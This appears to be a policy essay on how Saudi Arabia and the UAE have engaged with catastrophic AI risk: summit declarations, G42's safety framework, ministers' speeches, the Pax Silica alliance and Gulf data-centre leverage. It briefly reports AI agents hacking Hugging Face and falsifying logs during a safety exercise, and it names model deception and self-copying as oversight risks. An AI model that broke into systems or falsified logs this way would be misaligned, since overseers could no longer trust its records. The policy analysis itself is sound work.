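Both states backed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), along with 26 other countries and the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and that people might fail to control them. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

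Six months later, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) went into much more detail. It again lists both states, but not China. The ministers described two severe risks. A model might give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

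The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) does not mention thresholds. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific danger they promised to keep working on was the risk to "information integrity" (roughly, false or manipulated content). A year later in New Delhi, according to the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments said it was important to better understand the "potential security aspects" of AI and praised "industry-led voluntary measures". Singh et al., in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India collection, describe a shift from existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) to "secure and trusted AI".

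| Text | Saudi Arabia | Emirates | What it says on catastrophic risk | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Warns of catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | Nothing binding; countries resolve to cooperate and build policies based on risk |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Describes help with chemical or biological weapons, and evasion of human oversight | Nothing binding; ministers plan to propose danger thresholds before Paris |
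| Paris statement, 2025 | Not on the lists from February 2025 | Yes | Nothing specific | Nothing on frontier models |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Nothing specific | Nothing; the declaration calls its guidelines and principles voluntary |

The texts became much weaker on catastrophic risk after 2024, and the Emirates signed all of them. Many other governments did too, so this isn't evidence that the Emirates wanted weaker texts, but it does suggest that they accept whatever subject the host chooses. They also signed in Seoul without China and in Paris without the United States, which suggests that Abu Dhabi may be willing to act before both powers agree. However, the Seoul text committed them to very little, and the Paris text to even less.

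Saudi Arabia is missing from both the list that the French presidency released on the closing day and the version on the Canadian prime minister's website, AI Action Summit (2025), which adds Cambodia, apparently a latecomer. The kingdom doesn't seem to have explained its absence, and its reasons are hard to infer from the absence alone. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the two best-known holdouts, the United States and Britain, refused for very different reasons, and Britain complained partly that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. A country could therefore refuse because it found the statement too demanding or not demanding enough. Saudi Arabia may also simply have had nobody in Paris with the authority to sign. The references to human rights are an unlikely reason, since both earlier texts contained them too.

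### What Seoul asks of a country that imports its AI

A state without a frontier developer may feel that these texts are really about the United States and China. One clause in the Seoul statement supports this view, because in it the ministers recognised a growing role in promoting outside tests of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", and few if any Saudi or Emirati models would count as frontier models.

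But the ministers also recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their countries. This covers imported models, so by their own account the Saudi and Emirati governments have a role when Humain deploys Grok in Saudi Arabia or a bank in Dubai builds its customer service on an American model. This is probably the most demanding sentence on frontier AI that either state has signed. It has no deadline, and "recognize our role" is weaker than "will", but other governments can ask the two states about it.

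A serious framework for imported models would not need a large laboratory. The Saudi government could require Humain to obtain the developer's test results, and ideally an outside institute's, before offering each new version of Grok to ministries. It could also decide in advance which results would stop the deployment. xAI might refuse to share its results with a single mid-sized customer, but refusing would be harder if several governments asked for them.

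Saudi Arabia launched a national framework for managing AI risks in 2026, and such rules might belong there. Alghamdi listed it among the kingdom's achievements in September, next to a scheme of AI ethics badges, according to Xinhua's Arabic service. In that account he did not say which risks it covers. The title could fit either a guide for ministries that buy chatbots or a set of rules for frontier models. To fit what the ministers agreed in Seoul, the framework would have to cover foreign models, describe the abilities that make a model too dangerous and give somebody the power to keep such a model out of use. If it covers only bias, privacy and faulty software, it may still be useful, but it would not address the Seoul clause.

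The Emirates' new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority looks like the obvious body to write similar rules there. The country needs them at least as much, since Al Olama told the UN in July 2026 that the Emirates would bring agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) into half of government operations within two years.

### The smaller group that works on testing

Like Bletchley, the Seoul summit had two levels. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration with an annex on the science of AI safety, and the larger group of ministers signed its own statement the next day, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Neither Gulf state was in the smaller group. In the annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024),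 the leaders promised to coordinate safety research and praised the public institutes some of them had begun to set up.

At both summits, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates joined the broad agreement that frontier AI is dangerous but not the narrower one about testing it. This probably reflects the hosts' choice of partners more than the Gulf states' own views. The ten countries in the narrower Seoul agreement were the whole G7 plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea, which looks like a group chosen from friendly countries. Nothing suggests that either Gulf state asked to join and was turned away.

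The annex led to the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Neither Gulf state was a founding member. Kenya was, although it had not signed the annex and has no frontier developer, so countries that had not signed could join. It is not clear whether Saudi Arabia or the Emirates have tried to join since.

There is also no good sign that either state has an institute of its own to send. When Alghamdi listed what the kingdom had done on AI governance, he mentioned a data protection law, ethics principles, the risk framework and a training scheme for over a million people. A Saudi institute that tested advanced models would have belonged on that list, but he is not reported to have mentioned one. In the Emirates, the presidential adviser Faisal Al Bannai was still arguing in October 2026 that countries should build independent systems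 for testing. If his own country had an institute, he would probably have mentioned it.

Both states could take part in the network without setting up an AI safety institute like Britain's. The Seoul ministers spoke of working through AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", and they wanted testing methods that account for different languages and cultures. A university group in Abu Dhabi or ICAIRE in Riyadh could offer the network tests in Arabic, which its founding members would have trouble writing.

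### What Gulf companies have promised

Companies also made commitments in Seoul, and the Emirates were unusually well represented. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, lists sixteen organisations, including two from the Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII). South Korea, which co-hosted the summit, also had two, and only the United States had more. The sixteen promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks enough. No law enforces this promise, but it goes further than anything the two governments have signed because it covers a model's development as well as its release.

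The companies also agreed to publish policies explaining how they would make such decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025. G42 is on the list, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. TII is not, and neither are IBM, Mistral and three other members of the original sixteen.

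TII has a fair excuse for not having a detailed policy on catastrophic risk, because it no longer builds frontier models. Al Bannai, whose research council oversees TII, said that it first competed at the frontier of large language models and then turned more towards smaller, specialised ones, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026). The models in its Falcon-H1 family range from half a billion to 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. TII could still write a single page explaining why it has no detailed policy and promising a full one before it returns to the frontier. The Emirates could have TII do this before they ask others to keep their promises.

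No Saudi organisation was on the original list. Humain launched a year after the Seoul summit and three months after the British government last updated its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Humain is not among METR's twelve either. Its ALLaM model is unlikely to be near the frontier, so the company may not have seen a need to publish a policy. The most capable model Humain offers is presumably Grok, whose American developer, xAI, does have a published policy. Saudi users of Grok therefore depend on a policy that xAI can change.

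In New Delhi, companies signed the Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which cover data on how people use AI and tests in neglected languages. The fullest list of signatories, in The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers, but no Gulf company. A shorter list in Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* doesn't include any Gulf companies either. Both lists may be incomplete. Still, the absence is a little surprising, because the makers of Falcon and ALLaM would benefit from better testing in Arabic. India presented the pact as an agreement between the leading frontier companies and its own developers, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), so perhaps nobody asked the Gulf companies to sign.

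G42 was in New Delhi that week and signed a preliminary agreement with Credo AI, an American company that sells AI governance software, the day after India announced the commitments. Essaid (2026), in *G42 and Credo AI partner to embed 'Responsible AI' across Global South*, reports that the companies plan to offer governments and businesses risk-monitoring tools and help with policy and training. The work is mostly meant to prevent biased or opaque decisions. It might well benefit hospitals and other organizations in the Global South, but it has almost nothing to do with whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

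### G42's framework, step by step

G42's Frontier AI Safety Framework of February 2025 is the most detailed document that any Gulf organisation has published on the subject. On its website, G42 lists two kinds of ability that it tests for, help with biological weapons and automated cyberattacks, and mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions". In its press release, however, G42 said that the framework has clear thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity and "autonomous decision-making risks". The difference matters because loss of control belongs in the last category, and G42 has probably not decided how to measure a danger that it has yet to add to its list.

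G42 defines its thresholds as the points at which a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. The company tests for these abilities throughout a model's life, so a model that passes before release could still fail after an update. Setting the thresholds is a matter of judgement. METR (2025) noted in an earlier comparison of such policies that there is no agreement on what level of risk is acceptable. G42 is free to set its thresholds higher or lower than OpenAI's, and an outsider would have trouble saying which company is right.

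G42 says that if a model approaches a threshold, it will add safeguards, change how the model behaves or limit its deployment. For example, if a test showed that a new model could guide a biology student through most of the work of making a virus more infectious, G42 might train the model to refuse such questions, add a filter that blocks the answers, or offer the model only to customers it has checked. These steps are sensible, and the leading American companies use similar ones. But the announcement does not list stopping training as a response, whereas the Seoul commitments do cover development. Training a model carries some risk even if G42 keeps it from customers, because thieves might steal it.

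G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees compliance and responds to incidents. Aletihad lists Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, as the board's leader, and the head of technology risk, the general counsel and the head of responsible AI as its other members. All four are G42 managers. By February 2026 Jackson was group chief AI officer, according to Essaid. If he still led the board, the person in charge of the company's AI also decided when it was too dangerous to sell. Small safety teams often have this problem, and it makes the outside checks more important.

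G42 promised internal audits, a yearly external review and a transparency report with its main safety findings. METR and the French non-profit SaferAI helped it write the framework, which is a good sign because both know the subject and neither sells models, but their help doesn't show that G42 follows it. The first yearly review should have been due by about February 2026. Essaid's article from that month lists the framework's development among G42's credentials, but having a policy is weak evidence that it works. It would be much more convincing if G42 showed a model that it had delayed or changed because of a test result, or a review in which outsiders criticised the company.

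The framework is also in tension with G42's interest in open models. In July 2026 G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia had started, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). A company cannot recall a model that it has released for anyone to download. Users can remove the model's refusals and run it without any filter, so two of the framework's three responses would be of little use if somebody found a dangerous ability after the release. Supporters of open models would answer that openness lets many more people look for such flaws, and that a poor country's safety institute can examine an open model without asking a company's permission. Both points are true, and they are good reasons to open models that are well below the thresholds. But a model close to a threshold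 would need all its testing before release, and G42's framework would need to be much stricter about that testing.

### Al Olama's case for governing outcomes

Ministers' speeches are a better guide than company policies to how a government might use a summit. The most important Emirati speech so far is Al Olama's at the UN Dialogue in July 2026. According to the official account carried by Zawya, he asked governments to stop focusing on regulating technology and instead govern its impact and outcomes. He also asked them to focus less on individual models and more on "integrated ecosystems" of governments, important industries and society.

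For most uses of AI this is a sensible approach. If a city uses a model to decide on housing benefits, a regulator can count how many people it wrongly turns down and order the city to fix the errors and compensate the victims, without knowing how the model works. The same model may be harmless in one office and harmful in another, so a rule about the model alone would miss the problem. Rules about technology also go out of date quickly. And since the Emirates buy many of the models they use, they can most easily control what happens within their borders.

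Al Olama's approach of governing outcomes works badly for catastrophic risk. If a model can help a terrorist make a virus, the regulator would have to wait until the terrorist succeeds, when it is too late to order a correction. The regulator could still impose fines and compensation, and the threat of these might make a developer more careful. But no company could pay for a pandemic, so the threat is weakest for the largest harms.

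Taken literally, his position also rules out limits on training, because a government that capped the computing power for a single training run would be regulating technology before anyone had used the model. His position on testing before release is less clear. If "outcomes" means harm that has already happened, a test comes too early to count as regulating outcomes. But Al Olama could also mean that governments should decide which outcomes are unacceptable and then work backwards to prevent them. The Seoul thresholds follow this approach, since they are based on whether a model makes outcomes such as a chemical attack more likely. On this reading, he does not object to testing individual models.

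The official summary is too short to show which he meant. Asking him before 2028 whether a government should be able to stop a model that has not yet harmed anybody would make his position clearer. If he said yes, he would disagree with people who want stricter rules for frontier AI mostly about wording. If he said no, the Emirates would be hosting the summit with a position that is hard to reconcile with the statement they signed in Seoul.

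Governing outcomes also requires people to report bad ones, which is awkward for the Emirates. If an AI agent in a ministry wrongly cancelled a thousand residence permits, a regulator would learn of it fastest from angry residents, journalists and lawyers. But people who fear punishment for criticising the state are less likely to complain, so the government could easily conclude from the lack of complaints that its agents were working well.

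*Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* (Combs, 2026) reports that Al Olama also told the UN that governments must give priority to access to technology and infrastructure. Wide access could be a safeguard against tyranny, since no single company or state would then control the technology. But wider access to powerful models also gives more people the chance to misuse them, for example to design viruses.

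### Al Bannai's case for independent tests

Three months later in Abu Dhabi, Al Bannai took a rather different position. According to Khaleej Times, he argued that the organisation that builds a model should not be the only one to declare it safe, and he wanted independent reviews of frontier models and safety standards that change as the models do. This is quite close to what Britain wanted at Bletchley. It is also hard to reconcile with shifting attention away from individual models, since a reviewer has to review a particular model.

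The two men may not have meant to contradict each other. They run separate organisations, and one was addressing diplomats while the other was addressing a technology conference. Al Bannai also came nearer to Al Olama in wanting scrutiny to depend on where people use AI. He distinguished between AI writing an email and AI making decisions in a hospital or in traffic.

That distinction works for accidents but not for misuse. A traffic system needs more checks than an email assistant if the fear is that it will make a mistake. But someone who wanted help with a biological weapon would probably ask a general chatbot, the same sort of product that writes emails. Inspectors who sorted AI systems by official purpose would give that chatbot low priority. For catastrophic risk, they would have to look at what a model can do, whatever it is sold for.

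TII is developing AgentGuard, a product meant to stop AI agents from taking actions they should not. Asked in effect whether it would be enough, Al Bannai said it would not cover every case but was "better than nothing". The Emirates could start to show that they meant the part about independent reviews by letting outsiders try to break AgentGuard and publish what they find.

### Saudi words on advanced AI

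Saudi officials have mostly talked about ethics. In New Delhi, SDAIA sent Abdulrahman Habib, by then its deputy chief strategy officer, to a session on scientific cooperation. He spoke about the responsible and ethical use of AI and the kingdom's efforts to balance innovation with governance, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia highlights responsible leadership at AI Impact Summit in India* (2026). Nothing in that account concerns frontier models, but the session was about using AI for people and the planet, which gave speakers little reason to bring up risks such as bioweapons.

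Alghamdi came closer when he opened the UNESCO forum in Riyadh on 15 September 2026. He said that worries about the fast development of advanced AI require countries to build on UNESCO's ethical principles and put them into practice. He called for policies, effective tools for managing risk, and institutions able to use them (Hassan, 2026, *'Turn shared principles into action,' Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*).

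Alghamdi asked for policies that are *qabila lil-tanfidh*, which can mean "enforceable" but also just "practicable". An enforceable policy needs an inspector and a penalty, while a practicable one may need only a handbook for officials. The rest of the sentence, which mentions tools and institutions, fits either translation, but SDAIA's record of courses and guidelines fits "practicable" better.

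Alghamdi's starting point is also a limitation, because UNESCO's principles set no danger level for frontier models and a government that followed his advice would have to add one. The Seoul ministers, including Saudi Arabia's, had already described the relevant dangers, so he could have built on their text as well. Perhaps he didn't because he was speaking at UNESCO's own event. If SDAIA combined UNESCO's principles with the Seoul text in its risk framework, Saudi Arabia would have something on frontier AI to offer other countries that buy their models from abroad.

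### Whether either answered the calls to slow down

Between July and September 2026, several people, most prominently Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for slower frontier AI development. Al Olama spoke at the UN in early July, before most of these calls. Alghamdi spoke three days after Amodei's call and mentioned the worries behind it, but he is not reported to have taken a position on slowing down. This does not imply opposition, since he had very little time to clear a new position with the crown prince, if he wanted one, and his subject was ethics.

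Al Bannai came nearest to an answer when he said in Abu Dhabi on 6 October that "nobody is going to slow down" because everyone was "pushing ahead at full steam". He meant this as a prediction rather than a refusal, and used it to argue that governments should spend their effort on testing. But such predictions can be partly self-fulfilling, because developers are less willing to wait if they expect their rivals to carry on, and governments are less willing to ask for a delay if they expect to be ignored. The remark is slightly discouraging from an adviser to the president of a country that will host the AI summit, though it does not commit the Emirates to anything, and they could still put the question on their programme in 2028.

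## Whether money and computing power give the Gulf a say over catastrophic risk

Al Bannai predicted that nobody would slow down, but neither he nor his government makes that decision. Developers and the US and Chinese governments make most of the decisions that affect catastrophic risk, and the EU makes a few. But Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have money to invest and sites with enough electricity for large data centres, and developers need both. A developer that needed them badly enough might agree to contract terms that its own government would never accept in a summit declaration.

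### Who decided what in 2026

The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld a new model called Mythos in the spring because it was too powerful and unpredictable. People in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems. A state with a real say over catastrophic risk could influence such a decision, but nothing suggests that Anthropic consulted anyone in Saudi Arabia or the UAE.

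The European Commission has more formal power than any Gulf government. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand a developer's documents, test a general-purpose model and, as a last resort, order the developer to take it off the European market. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. In February it was already investigating Grok over sexualised deepfake images, under separate rules for online platforms. Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) mentions that investigation in its report on Saudi money for Grok's developer. Humain was about to bring Grok to Saudi Arabia, but the scrutiny came from the EU. The EU has this leverage because few developers want to lose 450 million potential users. Saudi Arabia could pass a similar law, but it has less than a tenth as many people.

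Governments can also learn about a model by testing it, as the British institute does. Testing may become part of diplomacy between the United States and China. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that he expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" with China, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A state without a testing institute has little to contribute to such an exchange.

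### The United States and China talk without a host

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI, so the title does not mean that the talks are about machines cleverer than people. The two governments' shared worries include hacking, bioweapons and AI agents that escape control.

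Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He seems willing to discuss particular dangers with Xi but not to let a larger group of countries write rules, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to broker such rules at a summit.

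American and Chinese officials have discussed AI in California, Switzerland, Peru, Washington and Shenzhen. Nobody appears to have publicly proposed holding such talks in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi would be a plausible venue, since it has hosted American-mediated talks between Russia and Ukraine. Gulf News' *UAE President receives US delegation participating in trilateral talks* presents its hosting of those talks as a sign of international confidence in the UAE.

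The 2024 talks in Switzerland suggest that a host country has little influence over what talks achieve. Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Switzerland could do little about that. Later that year in Peru, the United States and China did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They returned to the subject in 2026 mainly because Mythos had alarmed both governments.

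The planned US-China incident channel may still give a Gulf state a role. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. But an American developer's agent might be running on a computer in Abu Dhabi when it breaks into a Chinese network. The Chinese would trace the attack to the Emirates, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would leave out the people who could shut the agent down. The Emirates could reasonably ask to be included in the procedure, even if they are not included in the talks.

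### Calls to slow down or keep control

Other governments have mostly issued appeals. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and Finland's transport and communications minister said the Bridgetown summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The call is supported by 32 states and the European Commission. Another call, from a summit hosted by France's president, Emmanuel Macron, is supported by only 17 states but also by ten AI developers, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The French call may be more useful because developers can act on it themselves. These totals do not show whether either Gulf state signed.

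Amodei addressed his September call for a slower pace to the rest of the industry, so the other developers' answers mattered most.

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised worries about AI during the UN General Assembly's main week in 2026, up from three in 2017. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that at Bridgetown in November, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that countries would use the framework to build their own safety bodies, and that it would not be a treaty or a regulation.

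Gulf money could help the countries least able to cope when a model causes harm, though it would not directly influence frontier developers. Gill pointed out that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer incidents, while low-income countries have six. Participants at Bridgetown also proposed regional pools of graphics processors that poorer countries could share. Saudi Arabia or the Emirates could pay for a dozen new response teams and set aside part of a pool for safety testing. Noura Al Kaabi, the Emirati minister at the summit, is not reported to have offered this.

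### The Emirates inside Pax Silica, Saudi Arabia outside

Pax Silica is much closer to the American government than any of these appeals. Semafor's *Global powers target Gulf AI collaborations* (2025) reports that the Emirates were among the eight countries invited to its first meeting in December 2025, and that Saudi Arabia was not invited. On 14 January 2026 the Emirates became the ninth country to sign the alliance's founding declaration, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security*. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, said at the time that talks with Saudi Arabia were in the "early stages", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). The kingdom does not appear to have joined since.

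The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the Emirates and Britain. Saudi Arabia was also absent from this signing. Omran Sharaf, who had spoken for the Emirates on AI at the Security Council, attended the ceremony, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Helberg's alliance has thus given the Emirates a place in a small group with the United States that Saudi Arabia does not have, though both are American partners.

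The signatories want to protect AI technology from theft and from "undue access, influence, or control", according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that the signatories plan five working groups, on innovation-friendly policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure supply-chain hubs, and AI security and resilience.

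The security group has some bearing on catastrophic risk, because thieves could misuse a stolen frontier model. Sharaf discussed end-to-end model security with the president of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, at the San Francisco meeting, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). If the group set strict standards for guarding models in foreign data centres, the Emirates would have helped reduce a real danger. However, the five subjects do not include testing a model for dangerous abilities or deciding when to hold one back.

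The participants also discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, so it may be possible to judge the groups by their work before the Geneva summit in June 2027.

### The Saudi stake in xAI

Humain invested $3 billion in xAI early in 2026 as part of a $20 billion funding round, according to Verdict's *HUMAIN takes minority stake in xAI with $3bn investment*. That is 15 percent of the round, enough that xAI would want to keep Humain happy. Humain called itself a "significant minority shareholder".

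SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, then took over xAI, and Humain's holding became SpaceX shares. The merger was worth $1.25 trillion, according to insider.gr's *Η σαουδαραβική Humain επενδύει 3 δισ. δολ. στην xAI του Μασκ*. If Humain's shares were still worth $3 billion, it owned about 0.24 percent of the combined company. A stake that small does not let Humain appoint a director or stop a model's release, and Musk controls the company.

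A small shareholder can negotiate special rights, such as early access to safety test results. If Humain did, neither it nor xAI seems to have announced it. The best time to ask was before Humain invested, when xAI still needed money to complete the funding round.

American law makes it difficult for Gulf investors to get strong rights in AI companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, can review even small foreign stakes in sensitive technology companies if they come with a board seat, access to confidential technical information or a part in important decisions. A shareholder would need at least one of these to influence the release of a frontier model. Gulf investors can buy a stake without such rights fairly easily. Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister of state, said that membership of Pax Silica would speed up Emirati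 investments under the committee's rules. He also spoke of "seats on the table", but a faster review would not in itself give investors a right to influence decisions.

Humain also plans to build more than 500 megawatts of computing capacity with xAI in Saudi Arabia. In October it announced a smaller, 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A data centre could give Humain more influence than the shares, since xAI would depend on the site every day.

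### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The Emirates are going further in the same direction. They are building a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the American and Emirati governments announced during Trump's visit in 2025. Its best-known project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster. Under the plan announced in May 2025, G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle operate it. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, bought shares in xAI in the same funding round as Humain.

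i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026) describes the Emirati aim as building the infrastructure that AI needs, without trying to rival the United States in the best models or chips. This looks like a sensible business plan. It also means that the Emirates will own the buildings in which other people's frontier models run.

The division of work in Abu Dhabi matters for safety. G42 can presumably set terms for the use of its land, power and buildings. OpenAI and Oracle run the computers, so their staff decide which model runs and who can use it. The contract may also give G42 some right to information, but the public plan does not mention one.

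### From data centres to leverage

The argument that computing could turn hosting into influence needs all five of these claims:

1. Developers need Gulf money and electricity more than they need to avoid Gulf conditions.
2. The owner of a data centre can find out what a model is doing there, or stop it.
3. A Gulf government would use this power to reduce catastrophic risk, even if it lost business.
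4. The developer would then change its behaviour instead of moving its work elsewhere.
5. A state that hosts summits could persuade other owners of data centres to adopt the same conditions.

The last claim connects the business to diplomacy, since Abu Dhabi could get a good clause in one contract without hosting anything.

### What the owner of a building can see and stop

A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called its weights. To run the model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to put a copy of the weights on computers there. G42 would not automatically be able to read them, because OpenAI can keep the file encrypted on disk and recent AI chips can keep much of the data encrypted while they process it. A state with enough experts and physical access might get past these defences, but it would risk losing every American partner it has.

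Even from outside the computers, the owner can see how much electricity the site uses and how much data goes in and out. Thousands of chips training one model tend to work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, while a chatbot's power use mostly follows its users' daily routine. G42 might therefore notice that a large training run was under way, but it could not tell from the power use whether the model was learning to design a virus.

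Real inspection would require the developer to cooperate, for instance by giving an outside institute access to the model. The American partners in Pax Silica want to prevent undue access to sensitive technology, so they might well object to Emirati officials inspecting a frontier model. An independent inspector whom both governments accepted would be easier to defend.

Switching off a data centre is simpler, because the owner can stop everything at the site by cutting the electricity or the internet connection. But a Gulf state cannot stop a model this way, because the developer has copies elsewhere. If the site was training a new model, engineers could move the last saved version to another data centre and lose perhaps a few hours of work, although finding enough free chips might take much longer. If the site was answering users' questions, the developer would send them to another site.

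The switch would be most useful against an attack coming from the site itself. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026 and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. If something similar started in Abu Dhabi, G42's modest power to disconnect the agents could matter a great deal. It could cut them off within minutes if somebody noticed the attack. G42 might also have its own records of the network traffic, which would be harder for the agents to falsify than the developer's logs.

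### Whether a Gulf government would use it

Humain has good commercial reasons to be undemanding with the developers that rent its data centres. It wants three gigawatts of data centres by 2030 (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). A gigawatt with its chips costs tens of billions of dollars, so Aramco's $2.6 billion pays for only a small part of this. Humain is therefore preparing to sell shares to the public and raise billions more. It may also have trouble finding customers (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). A company in this position would be reluctant to threaten the first American developer that moved in with a power cut.

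The Emirates already have more American partners, but they also want to seem reliable. If G42 stopped a customer's training run over a disputed safety test, other customers would wonder whether they were next. Al Olama also prefers governing outcomes to governing models, which gives little support for stopping a model before it has done harm.

I expect both states to accept a clause on stopping AI agents that are carrying out an attack long before they accept a right to halt training. The Emirates would not want Chinese or American officials to trace a cyberattack to Abu Dhabi and find that G42 had let it continue. Cloud companies already suspend customers who use their servers to attack others, so the clause would extend a familiar rule.

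The switch's weakness also has an advantage, because a government could use a stronger one against a chatbot that criticised the ruling family while claiming to stop a dangerous model. Given how both states treat critics, a developer would be right to insist on a narrow clause that lists the emergencies it covers and has an outside expert check afterwards whether one occurred.

### Whether the developer would have to listen

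A developer that uses ten data centres of equal size, one of them rented from G42 in Abu Dhabi, would have a tenth less computing power if it lost that site, until it found a replacement. This would be expensive and inconvenient, but probably not enough to make it cancel an important release. G42 would lose the rent on the whole site and perhaps its next customer too. Because closing the site would hurt G42 as much as the developer, a threat to do so would not be very convincing. It would be more convincing if chips and electricity were so scarce that the developer could not replace the site for two years.

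The rivalry between the two states gives both less say over catastrophic risk. Humain, MGX and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund all invested in xAI's last funding round. If Humain had asked for an outside safety test as a condition, xAI could have turned to the other two for more money. If all three had asked together, xAI would have had to accept the test or find several billion dollars elsewhere. They might still have failed, because a popular AI company has many possible investors, but they would have risked little by asking.

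Summits could help prevent this kind of undercutting. In 2028 the Emirates could invite other countries with large data centres to agree on two or three standard clauses. One could require a developer to tell the site's owner about serious incidents within a day, and another to show that an independent institute had tested any frontier model running there. If enough countries signed, a developer could not avoid the clauses by moving to another country. But the United States has most of the large data centres, and a developer could keep its most sensitive work at home. The clauses would then apply mainly to models that the developer had already decided to release.

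The claims about leverage are strongest for the narrow purpose of learning about incidents and stopping attacks from Gulf territory, but they are weak for the most important decisions, which are whether to train a more dangerous model and when to release it.

### What Washington can demand in return

American companies supply most of the chips in Gulf data centres, and the US government decides whether those chips may be sold abroad. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Both companies will have to keep seeking US approval, because a data centre needs new chips every few years to stay competitive.

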